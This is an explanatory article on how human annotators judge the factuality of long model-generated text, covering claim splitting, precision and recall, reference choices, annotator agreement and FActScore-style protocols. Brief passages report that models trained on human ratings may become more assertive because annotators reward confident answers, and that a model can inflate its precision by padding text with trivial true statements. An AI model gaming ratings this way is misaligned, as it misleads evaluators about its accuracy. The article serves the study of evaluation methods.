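# Measuring the factuality of long generated text with human annotators

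## What people are asked to judge

In factuality annotation, people called annotators follow written instructions to judge how much of a text is true. The text comes mainly from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can write a biography, a summary or a research report, but they can include false statements that read as smoothly as the true ones. Some annotators are crowdworkers who earn a few cents per task, and others are fact-checkers or specialists in the subject. Researchers use their labels to help decide which models count as accurate and to test programs that might replace human checking.

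The difficulty starts with length. Here is an invented biography of an invented engineer, of the kind a model might produce on request:

> Ilse Varga was a civil engineer who grew up in Szeged, Hungary. She studied in Vienna and moved to Canada in 1948. She designed the Marrow River Bridge, which opened in 1962. She won the Dominion Medal for engineering twice. No bridge designer of her generation had a finer eye. She published a memoir, *Long Spans*, in 1979 and died in 1994.

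Suppose that Varga studied in Budapest and won the medal only once, and that the other checkable details are right. Calling the biography "true" would then be wrong, but calling it "false" would be little better, because that would give it the same verdict as one that got everything wrong. Judging each sentence separately helps only in part, because the second sentence is half right. Such sentences are common. In *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

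The fifth sentence is an opinion, so no document could settle it. Other statements can't be checked because their subject is unclear out of context. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", where nobody can tell what "this" refers to. They collected statements from 14 public test sets for fact-checking programs and used a language model to screen out those that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, which removed about 42% of the examples.

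### Claims, precision and two meanings of "factual"

The usual remedy is to cut the text into claims. A claim (many researchers write "atomic fact") is a short statement carrying one piece of information, taken from a longer text so that a person can judge it alone. The Varga biography yields ten: two from every sentence except the fourth and fifth, which yield one each. Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that annotators judge supported:

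factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims judged

Seven of the ten claims are true, two are false and one is an opinion. The text scores 70% if the opinion counts as a failure and 78% (seven of nine) if the annotators exclude it, so even a text this short can't be given a single score without a rule for opinions.

Precision doesn't measure what a text leaves out. A biography that said only "Ilse Varga was a civil engineer" would score 100% if that were true. Some studies therefore also measure recall, the share of the information that should be in a text that is actually there. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), annotators measured precision by checking the claims in a generated conclusion against a full medical review, then measured recall by checking the claims in the human authors' conclusion against the generated one.

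Factuality is whether the content of a text is true or, in practice, whether a stated body of evidence supports it. Faithfulness is whether the source document behind a text supports its content, true or not. Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use "factuality" for consistency with the input articles, which is faithfulness, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still found overlapping sets of terms across the literature. A reader comparing two "factuality" scores should first find out what material the annotators checked the text against.

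### Four things to judge against

Annotators cannot consult the truth directly. They compare each claim with something they can read, the reference, and there are four main kinds.

A source document is the text the model worked from, such as the news articles behind a summary. Dreyer and colleagues told annotators to reject any sentence that contradicted the articles or added a fact not in them, such as the time a fire broke out. The instructions in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) forbade annotators to use any outside knowledge. When the model writes from memory, there is no source document, but annotators can use an encyclopedia instead. Min and colleagues used the English Wikipedia. A reference output is a text, usually written by a human, that answers the same prompt as the generated one. The last option is the open web, where annotators may search for any evidence.

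The choice of evidence changes the verdicts. Suppose the model wrote the Varga biography from a newspaper obituary that mistakenly gave Vienna instead of Budapest. The encyclopedia article gives Budapest but doesn't mention the memoir. The reference output, a two-sentence biography by a human writer, covers only the bridge and the medal. An online library catalogue lists the memoir.

| Claim | Source document | Encyclopedia | Reference output | Open web |
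|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varga designed the Marrow River Bridge | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| Varga studied in Vienna | supported | contradicted | absent | contradicted |
| Varga published a memoir in 1979 | absent | absent | absent | supported |

The claim about Vienna is faithful but false. The claim about the memoir is true, but an annotator allowed to consult only the encyclopedia has to mark it unsupported, which lowers factual precision (leaving out the opinion) from 78% to 67%. Min and colleagues found real cases of this when they searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people. Three were true, including one that gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which was missing from Wikipedia but listed on Google Books.

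The verdict on an answer can depend on how annotators treat a claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalized the two possible policies as rules for judging answers to quiz questions. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it fails only if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if a specific claim in it (a date, a name, a number) is false. Both rules pass a correct answer with no added detail, and both fail a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, which fails under the faithfulness rule and passes under the factual-correctness rule.

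### From a pile of texts to a score

The first step, sampling, already affects the result. Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across categories of fame and nationality, and asked three systems for a biography of each. ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, so a sample of celebrities would have overstated its precision. Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions and kept all three models' answers to each, giving 900 question-answer pairs, so that no model had an easier set than another.

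Next, people divide the texts into claims or correct a program's division. They do not always divide a text the same way. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), three annotators worked through the same 100 sentences, and the researchers measured agreement only on the 65 in which all three had picked out the same claims.

Annotators then need instructions, because the meaning of "factual" is not obvious. *FECT* (2025), a study of machine-written claims about call-centre conversations, began without guidelines, and annotators interpreted the word differently. Their agreement was 0.28 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A written procedure for breaking each claim into parts and checking them raised it to 0.58, which is still only moderate.

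Many studies also test their annotators, since some may not follow the instructions. Dreyer and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and set a three-question entrance test that about 15% of candidates passed. Among the summaries to be judged, they also included some whose correct labels they already knew. If an annotator's accuracy on these fell below a threshold, the researchers discarded all of that person's answers and collected new ones.

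Labelling is slow, so most studies reduce the work somewhere. Dreyer and colleagues asked about one randomly chosen sentence per summary and showed only the nine article sentences most similar to it. This is risky because a faithful sentence will look invented if its support is in the part left out. Professional news editors had earlier judged seven sets of 150 complete summaries against the complete articles, and the crowdworkers' factuality rates for the same sets correlated with the editors' at 0.88, which offers some reassurance. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators recorded the web address and passage behind each verdict, which lets someone else retrace it. They could also label opinions "Unevaluable" and garbled claims "Unclear".

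After labelling, researchers measure how much the annotators agree, using percent agreement or a statistic that allows for chance, such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. They report this figure because most claims have no answer key. If two people following the same instructions choose different labels, the score depends on who did the labelling. To save money, researchers often have a second person label only part of the material. Valjakka and colleagues had one annotator label all 900 answers and another label 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81. They warn that such a figure does not show that the labels measure what they are meant to measure. For example, two annotators in a study of factual correctness could agree very well even if both applied the faithfulness rule instead.

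Annotators still disagree, and studies resolve this in different ways. Dreyer and colleagues collected three judgements per sentence and used a statistical model to infer the most likely label. The health study had its two experts discuss their disagreements and refine the guidelines before a second round, in which kappa rose by between 0.11 and 0.17. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* let "Supported" or "Refuted" override "not enough information", because the first two come with evidence. This rule and the rest of the automatic merging resolved 98% of the factuality labels, and two further annotators discussed the rest. The rule is sensible when one annotator has searched harder than the other, but it also lets an annotator who misread a passage override one who rightly found nothing. As a check, two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels matched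 on 94%. These annotators received the original passage along with the claim, so the check tested how people read the evidence but could not reveal better evidence that the first annotators had missed.

The last step, calculating an overall score, also involves a choice. Suppose a model writes one biography with 6 of 10 claims supported and another with 36 of 40. Averaging the two precisions gives 75%, but pooling the claims gives 42 of 50, or 84%. Min and colleagues average over texts and leave out prompts that a model declined to answer. Scores for large sets can be quite stable. When Dreyer and colleagues sent the same 600 summaries out twice, several weeks apart, the factuality rates were 91.2% and 92.0%.

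### Where the labels go

The most direct use is to rank models by their scores. The other two uses involve automatic factuality metrics, which are programs that score factuality without a person judging each text. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), most of them break a response into claims and have a language model check each claim against documents from a search.

Researchers usually test an automatic factuality metric by comparing its verdicts with human labels. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares the verdicts of one such metric, VeriScore, with two annotators' labels for 300 claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a grader with web access matched human judgements of claims 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had.

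The third use is training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs with higher scores, and those scores can come from a factuality metric. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two that work this way, one of which takes its reward from VeriScore. Human labels contribute indirectly here, since they are much of the reason for trusting the metric.

Labeling errors can distort both the scores of models and their ranking. Suppose annotators miss a share *m* of the false claims and never reject a true one. A model whose real precision is *p* will then score *p* + *m*(1 − *p*). If *m* is the same for every model, the scores are too high and the gaps between models too small, but the order doesn't change. The order can change if *m* varies. For example, a model with a real precision of 80% scores 82% if annotators miss 10% of its false claims, and ranks below a model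 with a real precision of 75% that scores 85% because they miss 40%.

There is evidence that *m* varies. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models answer the same kinds of prompt in a cautious or an authoritative tone. They then compared crowdworkers' labels with their own careful annotation of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, especially when the text was assertive.

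Annotators' mistakes also distort tests of metrics, because a metric that flags an error the annotators missed is marked wrong, while one that misses it too is marked right. Seo and colleagues re-examined 1,749 items from existing test sets and found 6.7% mislabelled and a further 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled items and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, dropped from second place to fifth among nine. The true number of bad labels may be higher, because they inspected by hand only items on which at least one of four language models disagreed with the original label, and so would have missed any mistakes that the annotators and all four models shared.

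A model trained on human ratings learns to produce whatever annotators reward, including answers they rate highly by mistake. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers tended to get higher marks for overall quality, and that crowdworkers were worst at spotting errors in them. They also offer preliminary evidence that training on human ratings makes models more assertive.

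## Dividing the text and choosing a scale

The quickest way to measure the factuality of a long text is to have someone read it and give it one mark, such as 4 out of 5 or 75 out of 100. The slower way is to ask a yes-or-no question about every small unit of the text (a sentence, a clause or a claim) and average the answers:

score of a text = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of units, and each *F* is 1 if the annotator finds that unit supported and 0 otherwise. If the units are claims, the result is factual precision.

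An annotator who gives the whole text a single score has to decide how much each error matters. Two people might find the same two errors in the biography of Ilse Varga, the wrong city of study and the extra medal, but give it scores of 60 and 85 because one thinks an invented medal is serious and the other thinks the text is mostly fine. If they label the claims one by one instead, they reach the same score.

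### One mark or many labels

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods directly. It begins with a survey of 162 papers, published between 2018 and 2022, that tested summarization systems on collections whose summaries averaged at least 150 words. Of these papers, 62% had no human evaluation, and another 11% had it only for short summaries. The other 44 papers evaluated long summaries by hand. In 37 of them, annotators judged whole summaries, usually on a graded scale or by picking the better of two, and in six they judged smaller units. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well the annotators agreed, although 33 had used several annotators per summary. Only two released the raw labels, so readers of most of these papers can't tell whether other annotators would have given similar scores.

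Krishna and colleagues compared whole-summary ratings with unit-level labels on the same 120 summaries, some written by people and some by models of the time. The summaries came from SQuALITY, which covers science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, and PubMed, which pairs biomedical articles with their abstracts. They reused whole-summary ratings out of 100 from SQuALITY's creators, and hired three freelancers to rate each PubMed summary from 0 to 5. For the unit-level labels, they split sentences into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation, because whole sentences held too much information. Three annotators then saw each clause highlighted in its summary and judged whether the source document supported it.

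The table gives the standard deviation of the annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. A smaller number means they gave more similar scores. For the summaries in the third row, the researchers stopped the models from copying six consecutive words from the article.

| Summaries | One rating per summary | Average of clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
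| PubMed, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Clause labels and whole-summary ratings put the systems in the same order, but the clause labels gave more precise results from the same number of summaries. When Krishna and colleagues correlated automatic metrics with the human scores for PubMed, the uncertainty in the correlation averaged 0.15 with clause labels and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings.

Some of the fall in spread comes from averaging, because disagreements about single clauses can cancel out. Suppose two annotators each reject four of a summary's 20 clauses, with no overlap. Both give it 80%, although they disagree about eight clauses. In the experiment, all three annotators gave the same label to 82% of the SQuALITY clauses and 74% of the PubMed ones, which is good agreement but not as close as the averaged scores make it look. The two methods also used different annotators, which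 may explain part of the difference in spread. The spread fell in all three settings, and I trust that more than the exact size of the fall.

The choice of annotators mattered as well. Krishna and colleagues screened candidates on clauses, half of which contained a planted error, so guessing would score 50%. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 62%, even though all had a good record on the site. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, scored 90%.

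Dividing the text can raise annotators' agreement on one criterion and lower it on another. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 to each of 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Six other physicians rated the answers, both as a whole and sentence by sentence (up to six sentences per answer), with three physicians assigned to each answer. Their agreement on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences, while their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A physician can check a statement about a drug by itself, but whether the statement is relevant depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Agreement on whether an answer warned of risks was low with either method, perhaps because the annotators had to notice what was missing.

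These figures are values of Randolph's kappa, which assumes that people labelling at random would use every label equally often. It comes out high when nearly all items deserve the same label, as nearly all sentences here did for correctness. Some of the rise may therefore reflect easy items rather than better judgement.

The method also changed which answers scored highest. When annotators rated whole answers, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, behind GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93). When annotators rated each sentence instead, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, ahead of GPT-4 (0.98) and Llama (0.93). Bologna and colleagues suspect that annotators rating whole answers gave the models credit for length and polish, since the physicians wrote the shortest answers. They did not test this separately, but answers with almost no incorrect sentences seem unlikely to deserve the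 lowest mark for correctness.

Annotators who give a whole summary one yes-or-no label may not apply the usual definition of faithfulness, under which a single unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias*, using four collections of summaries with human labels. They had five language models label every sentence, then calculated the minimum of each summary's sentence labels, which is 0 if any sentence fails, and the mean. A three-sentence summary with one bad sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators followed the strict rule, their labels should track the minimum. In two collections, the human labels tracked the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models, and in the other two they did so for three of the five.

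This evidence is indirect because error-prone models could produce the same pattern. If a model wrongly flags one sentence, the minimum drops to 0 while the mean barely changes. Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand and found the models' error rates low enough for the test to hold. They also found that in 2% to 40% of the summaries people had called faithful, depending on the collection, all five models had flagged a sentence. A human reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. This is more persuasive than the correlations because it shows errors in texts that annotators had passed. Some individual sentences that people had labelled faithful also contained an unsupported part.

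### Labelling less of the text

Rating an answer in smaller units takes longer. The physicians in the *CQA-Eval* study needed about 240 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence. Labeling only some of the units can save time.

Krishna and colleagues tested this on their existing labels. They drew a random half of each summary's clauses, with a different half for each annotator, and compared the resulting scores with those from all the clauses. The two rankings of summaries had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order, but the spread between annotators grew by 30–40%. On PubMed, scores based on 30% of the clauses or fewer varied more between annotators than whole-summary ratings did, which removes the main reason for dividing the text. Bologna and colleagues had a similar result with shorter texts. Scores from three sentences per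 answer correlated above 0.8 with scores from six, and labelling three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer.

Partial labelling works worst when errors are rare. A text with 30 claims, one of them false, has a precision of 96.7%. An annotator who labels a random 15 of those claims will miss the error half the time and score the text 100%, and will otherwise score it 93.3%. If three annotators each draw a random half independently, all three will miss the error one time in eight. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but argued that the systems of the day made plenty of errors. That argument gets weaker as models improve. Partial labelling can still estimate a model's average over many texts, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular text is free of errors.

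Another way to save effort is to help annotators find the evidence. Krishna and colleagues made 50 clauses false by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Some annotators saw no hints, while others saw sentences in the story that a program had highlighted as relevant or that the researchers had chosen by hand.

| Hints | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
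|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by a program | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Even ideal hints made no real difference to accuracy. They saved time at the start, but after a few clauses the annotators knew the story and no longer needed them. The annotators' comments suggest that hints were also limited because they helped most when a clause was correct and close to the wording of the source. When a clause was false, there was often nothing to highlight, and the annotator had to search the document before rejecting it. Most said they had to read the whole source anyway. This suggests that showing crowdworkers only the nine most similar sentences, as Dreyer and colleagues did, is riskier for long stories than for news articles.

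### FActScore's human protocol, step by step

Min and colleagues' score, FActScore, is the average defined above, but with smaller units (atomic facts) and a larger reference (Wikipedia). They rejected a "partly supported" label for sentences because annotators may disagree about what counts as partial.

1. The researchers collected biographies of the 183 people from InstructGPT (a predecessor of ChatGPT), ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, and removed the refusals with a set of rules.
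2. InstructGPT cut every sentence into claims, and human annotators corrected the result. They split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.
3. A different group of annotators labelled each claim. If it clearly had nothing to do with the request, they marked it "irrelevant" and did not check it. Otherwise they looked for evidence in the English Wikipedia and chose "supported" or "not supported".
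4. For 10% of the people in the sample, two annotators worked separately on the same biographies. One annotator labelled each of the rest.

The annotators in step 3 were Upwork freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour test. They earned $15–25 an hour and received all three biographies of a person together, which saved time. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to label, or 10 to 15 cents a claim.

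The two annotators agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity AI. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, so alpha values for the same labels would be lower. They also cover biographies of only about 18 people. A single annotator labeled the biographies of the other 90% of people, so any mistake by that annotator directly affected the score.

Min and colleagues sorted a set of disagreements by cause. The percentages they report are consistent with a sample of as few as 19 disagreements, so the differences between causes mean little.

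| Reason for disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the fact | 21% | Gerhard Fischer "is an inventor": Wikipedia calls him one, but someone else had invented the metal detector decades earlier |
| Subjective claim | 21% | Chadwick Boseman became a "pioneer" |
| Annotator's mistake | 21% | The evidence that Jack Leach bats left-handed was in a table on the England cricket team's page |
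| Likely but not stated | 16% | Leach "has since" joined the England Test team: he is a member, but the date is unclear |
| Depends on strictness | 11% | A building was Edmonton's first with LEED certification (a green-building standard): Wikipedia says the first to reach LEED Gold |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | Tim Fischer became an ambassador in 2008 or 2009 |
| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |

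In about 70% of the cases (the first two rows, plus "likely but not stated" and "depends on strictness"), two careful people could read the same page and choose different labels. FActScore's definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the reference supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they nearly meet that condition, and they warn against using the score for debatable subjects. Better training might remove the mistakes in the third row, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements about questions such as what makes someone an inventor.

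The treatment of "irrelevant" claims has a large effect on the score. Annotators marked 64.9% of the material from Perplexity AI as supported, 11.1% as not supported and 14.8% as irrelevant, and the rest was refusals. The published score of 71.5% includes irrelevant claims in the denominator, so they count as failures. Without them, the score would be about 85%. ChatGPT's score would rise less, from 58.3% to about 65%, so the gap between the two systems would grow from 13 percentage points to about 21.

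### What a list of claims leaves out

When a text is split into a list of claims, a claim can lose its subject or the condition under which the writer thought it held. How often this happens depends on the material and on how strictly the claims are checked. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses, some of which were biographies. Only one claim misstated the response, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense on their own.

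Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, found more problems in answers to real users' questions. Four annotators examined 451 claims from SAFE, an automatic metric that splits a response into claims and rewrites each one to stand alone. They judged 12.68% incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, about half had lost a condition, 38% had an ambiguous subject, and 6% left out one side of a comparison. According to one response, for example, the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting gold jewellery, but the extracted claim kept only the fall in price. The extracted claims also omitted an average of 1.24 links of time or cause per response.

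Dividing a biography probably does less harm than dividing an explanation or an argument, because a biography is mostly a list of separate facts. One remedy is to highlight each clause or sentence in the full text, as Krishna et al. and Bologna et al. did, so that annotators can see what came before it. However, a highlighted clause may still contain several facts.

Averaging also gives every claim the same weight. In Min and colleagues' study, a sentence in one biography said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three named television programmes. Only one of the appearances had support in Wikipedia. The sentence became eight claims, including one that the programme *ASAP* is a TV show and another that spelled out its initials. Annotators marked four claims supported, two not supported and two irrelevant. The sentence is 33% right if one counts the appearances, 50% right if one counts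 all eight claims, and 67% right if one leaves out the irrelevant claims. A model can raise its precision in the same way, by adding safe and trivial statements.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that are sensitive to importance, so that an error in a key claim counts for more. Deciding which claims are key is difficult. Krishna and colleagues note that in a medical summary the patients, the treatment and the outcome clearly matter most, but they doubt that one notion of importance would work across subjects and readers. Annotators could also disagree about the weights. Equal weighting is crude but easy to understand.

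The most serious loss from dividing a text occurs when every claim is true but the text as a whole is false. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a generated biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth date is that of a swimmer and the death date is that of a man of the same name in American football. An annotator who checks the claims separately will find support for each and score the biography 100%, although it describes a person who never existed.

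To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. Three freelancers then annotated 100 biographies from each of three models, using a modified score called D-FActScore:

1. Read the biography without looking anything up, and decide how many different people it seems to describe.
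2. Match each apparent person to one Wikipedia page.
3. Check every claim about that person against that page only.

The score is still the share of supported claims, but a fact about a different Dick Hanley no longer counts as supported. The annotators also scored the same biographies by the original method, which accepts support from any page.

| Model | Support from any page (FActScore) | Support from the matched page (D-FActScore) |
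|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu by the original method but lower by the modified one. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, so its individual claims were supported, but worse at distinguishing people who share a name. The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary biographies, because they chose every name for its ambiguity and the models are now old. But the flaw in the original method doesn't depend on which models are tested, and it can change how they rank.

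Restoring context made it harder to label claims consistently. Two annotators agreed on the number of people in 90–100% of the biographies they both read, but on 74–85% of claim labels. Agreement was lowest for Llama's biographies, which mixed people up the most. Each figure comes from only ten biographies.

D-FActScore addresses only mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee point out that a text could say Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first, and neither score would penalize the error. Catching it requires a separate claim for the causal link, which Liu and colleagues' method tries to add.

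### How extraction changes the score

If claims lose information when a program extracts them, their labels can change. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,168 claims from responses they chose because extraction problems were common in them. Annotators restored the missing context to the incomplete claims. An automatic checker with access to Google Search labelled the claims as supported, contradicted or undecided, both before and after the repair. The label changed for 24.9% of the repaired claims. The number supported fell sharply and the number contradicted rose, so the incomplete claims had made the responses look more accurate than they were. This is probably because vague claims are easier to support. For example, many web pages say that gold could lose much of its value, but few say what would happen if the demand for jewellery disappeared.

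The effect should be smaller for ordinary responses. If 12.68% of claims are incomplete, as in Liu and colleagues' first sample, and repairing them would change a quarter of their labels, then about 3% of all claims would get a different label. That could still alter the ranking of two models with close scores. This estimate is rough because a program assigned the labels and the rate of change came from unusually difficult responses. Human annotators might guess the missing condition or reject a claim as too vague.

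Extraction can also inflate a score by correcting the text. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a response with a wrong statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty, which the splitting program turns into a claim with the right date of birth. An annotator who sees only the claim will mark it supported and miss the error. To catch this, someone has to compare the claims with the original text, as Min and colleagues' annotators did in step 2.

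Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rescored existing biographies by ten language models after replacing the programs that split and checked the text in the automatic version of FActScore. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, and ChatGPT's from 71.6% to 46.5%. The order of the ten models did not change, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Because Lage and Ostermann changed the splitting and the checking together, their result can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

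The stable order is reassuring for ranking models that differ widely, as these did, with original scores from 17% to 73%. It is less reassuring for models with similar scores, or for models whose answers contain different amounts of irrelevant material. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, filtering out claims unrelated to the prompt lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, depending on how the model had been trained. A score such as "73% factual" therefore means little unless the study reports who or what divided the text, which claims were dropped, and whether anyone compared the claims with the original text.

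## Judging a text against a reference output

A reference output is usually an expert's answer. Annotators read it beside the generated text and rate how well the two agree.

Judging a text against a reference output takes less knowledge and less reading than checking it against the evidence. A person who knows no Chinese can judge a translation from Chinese by comparing it with a professional translator's English version. In a study of medical summaries described below, the published reviews covered an average of ten trials each, and the trial abstracts averaged 245 words. The annotators instead read each review's conclusion, which averaged 75 words. But 75 words can't contain everything true about ten trials, so a generated summary may include correct details that the reference lacks.

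### Claims the reference doesn't mention

Some instructions give claims that the reference doesn't address a separate label. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) gives explicit instructions, written for a language model but clear enough for a person to follow. A claim is "supported" if the clinician's reference summary states or entails it, "contradicted" if the two are incompatible, and "not addressed" otherwise. The checker may not use medical knowledge to mark a plausible claim as supported when the reference lacks it. Certainty counts as part of the claim, so a note that states pneumonia as a fact contradicts a reference that raises it only as a possibility.

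The rating guide in *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical answers in several languages, is more lenient. It has three grades: consistent with the reference, usable despite extra or imprecise content, and contradictory or clearly wrong. Under the guide, raters should not mark down a correct and relevant addition just because the reference lacks it. To follow that rule, they have to know whether the addition is correct, so the reference is no longer their only standard. They also should not treat every omitted detail as an error, but should lower the completeness score if the answer leaves out a safety warning.

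In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each judged 200 answers to open-ended questions as correct or incorrect. They saw the reference answer as context and could discard unclear or invalid questions. This method suits questions with several right answers, but it relies even more on the expert's own knowledge, so it would not suit crowdworkers.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a local historian wrote this reference answer about Ilse Varga's bridge:

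> Ilse Varga designed the Marrow River Bridge. Building began in 1958, and the bridge opened in 1962. The steel bridge replaced a ferry and cost nine million dollars.

A model gave this answer to the same question:

> Ilse Varga designed the Marrow River Bridge, a steel bridge that replaced a ferry. Building began in 1956, and the bridge opened in 1962. It is 410 metres long, has a footpath and was the longest bridge in Canada when it opened.

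Of the eight claims in the generated text, four match the reference (the designer, the steel, the ferry and the opening date), one contradicts it (the start date), and three are absent from it (the length, the footpath and the record). Suppose the claims about the length and the footpath are true and the claim about the record is false.

| Treatment of the three absent claims | Calculation | Factual precision |
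|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 4 ÷ 8 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
| Look them up and find two true | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |

An annotator who looks nothing up can say only that precision is between 50% and 88%, depending on how many of the three claims absent from the reference are true. Recall doesn't depend on those claims. It is 67%, because the generated text covers four of the reference's six claims.

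The rule can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose another model gives a shorter answer with four claims, three that match the reference and one that contradicts it. Its precision is 75% under every rule. The shorter answer scores higher than the longer one if absent claims count as wrong, lower if annotators leave them out, and the same if annotators look them up. Counting absent claims as wrong rewards a model for staying close to what the expert happened to write, while leaving them out lets a model invent claims about anything the expert didn't discuss without lowering its precision.

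### Doctors and the conclusions of medical reviews

When an annotator gives the whole text a single mark, other people can't see how the annotator made these choices. Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, where doctors rated machine-written summaries of randomized controlled trials. They took reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and had five versions of a language model called BART summarize the abstracts of the trials in each review. BART could read only about a thousand words or word fragments at a time and is now of historical interest, but the difficulties the doctors had in rating its summaries could arise with any model.

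The annotators answered four questions about each summary, on two pages. On the first page, they saw the summary without the reference. They rated how relevant it was to the title of the review on a three-point scale, and how understandable, coherent and free of self-contradiction it was on a five-point scale. The second page also showed the published conclusion. Annotators first gave the direction of its finding, for example whether the reviewers had found the treatment beneficial. They then rated from 1 to 5 how far the summary agreed with the key conclusions, and this rating was the measure of factuality.

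One of the researchers, a doctor experienced in assessing medical evidence, rated 50 summaries from ten reviews. Three candidates with medical training then rated the same summaries. Two gave high marks to everything, including summaries that plainly disagreed with the reference, and Wallace and colleagues rejected those two candidates. The third candidate agreed with the researcher on factuality with a weighted kappa of 0.535. Weighted kappa is related to Krippendorff's alpha and gives partial credit for ratings that are close. Wallace and colleagues considered this reasonable agreement and paid the third candidate about $1,500 to rate 500 summaries from 100 reviews.

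The researcher later rated the summaries from ten more of those reviews as a check. The two doctors still gave the same mark for relevance 80% of the time and for coherence 68% of the time. On factuality, however, their weighted kappa was 0.04, hardly better than chance. The researcher's marks were 1.62 points higher on average, a large gap on a five-point scale.

The first figure was probably too high, because Wallace and colleagues had picked the candidate who agreed best on a small set, and part of that agreement may have been luck. The second figure may be too low, because kappa falls when one annotator is consistently stricter, even if both rank the summaries in the same order. The doctors' rankings of the five systems did broadly agree. For example, both scored BART higher when the main findings were marked in its input than when they were not (3.46 against 2.92 for the hired doctor,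 3.70 against 3.35 for the researcher), although the researcher's 20 reviews were too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

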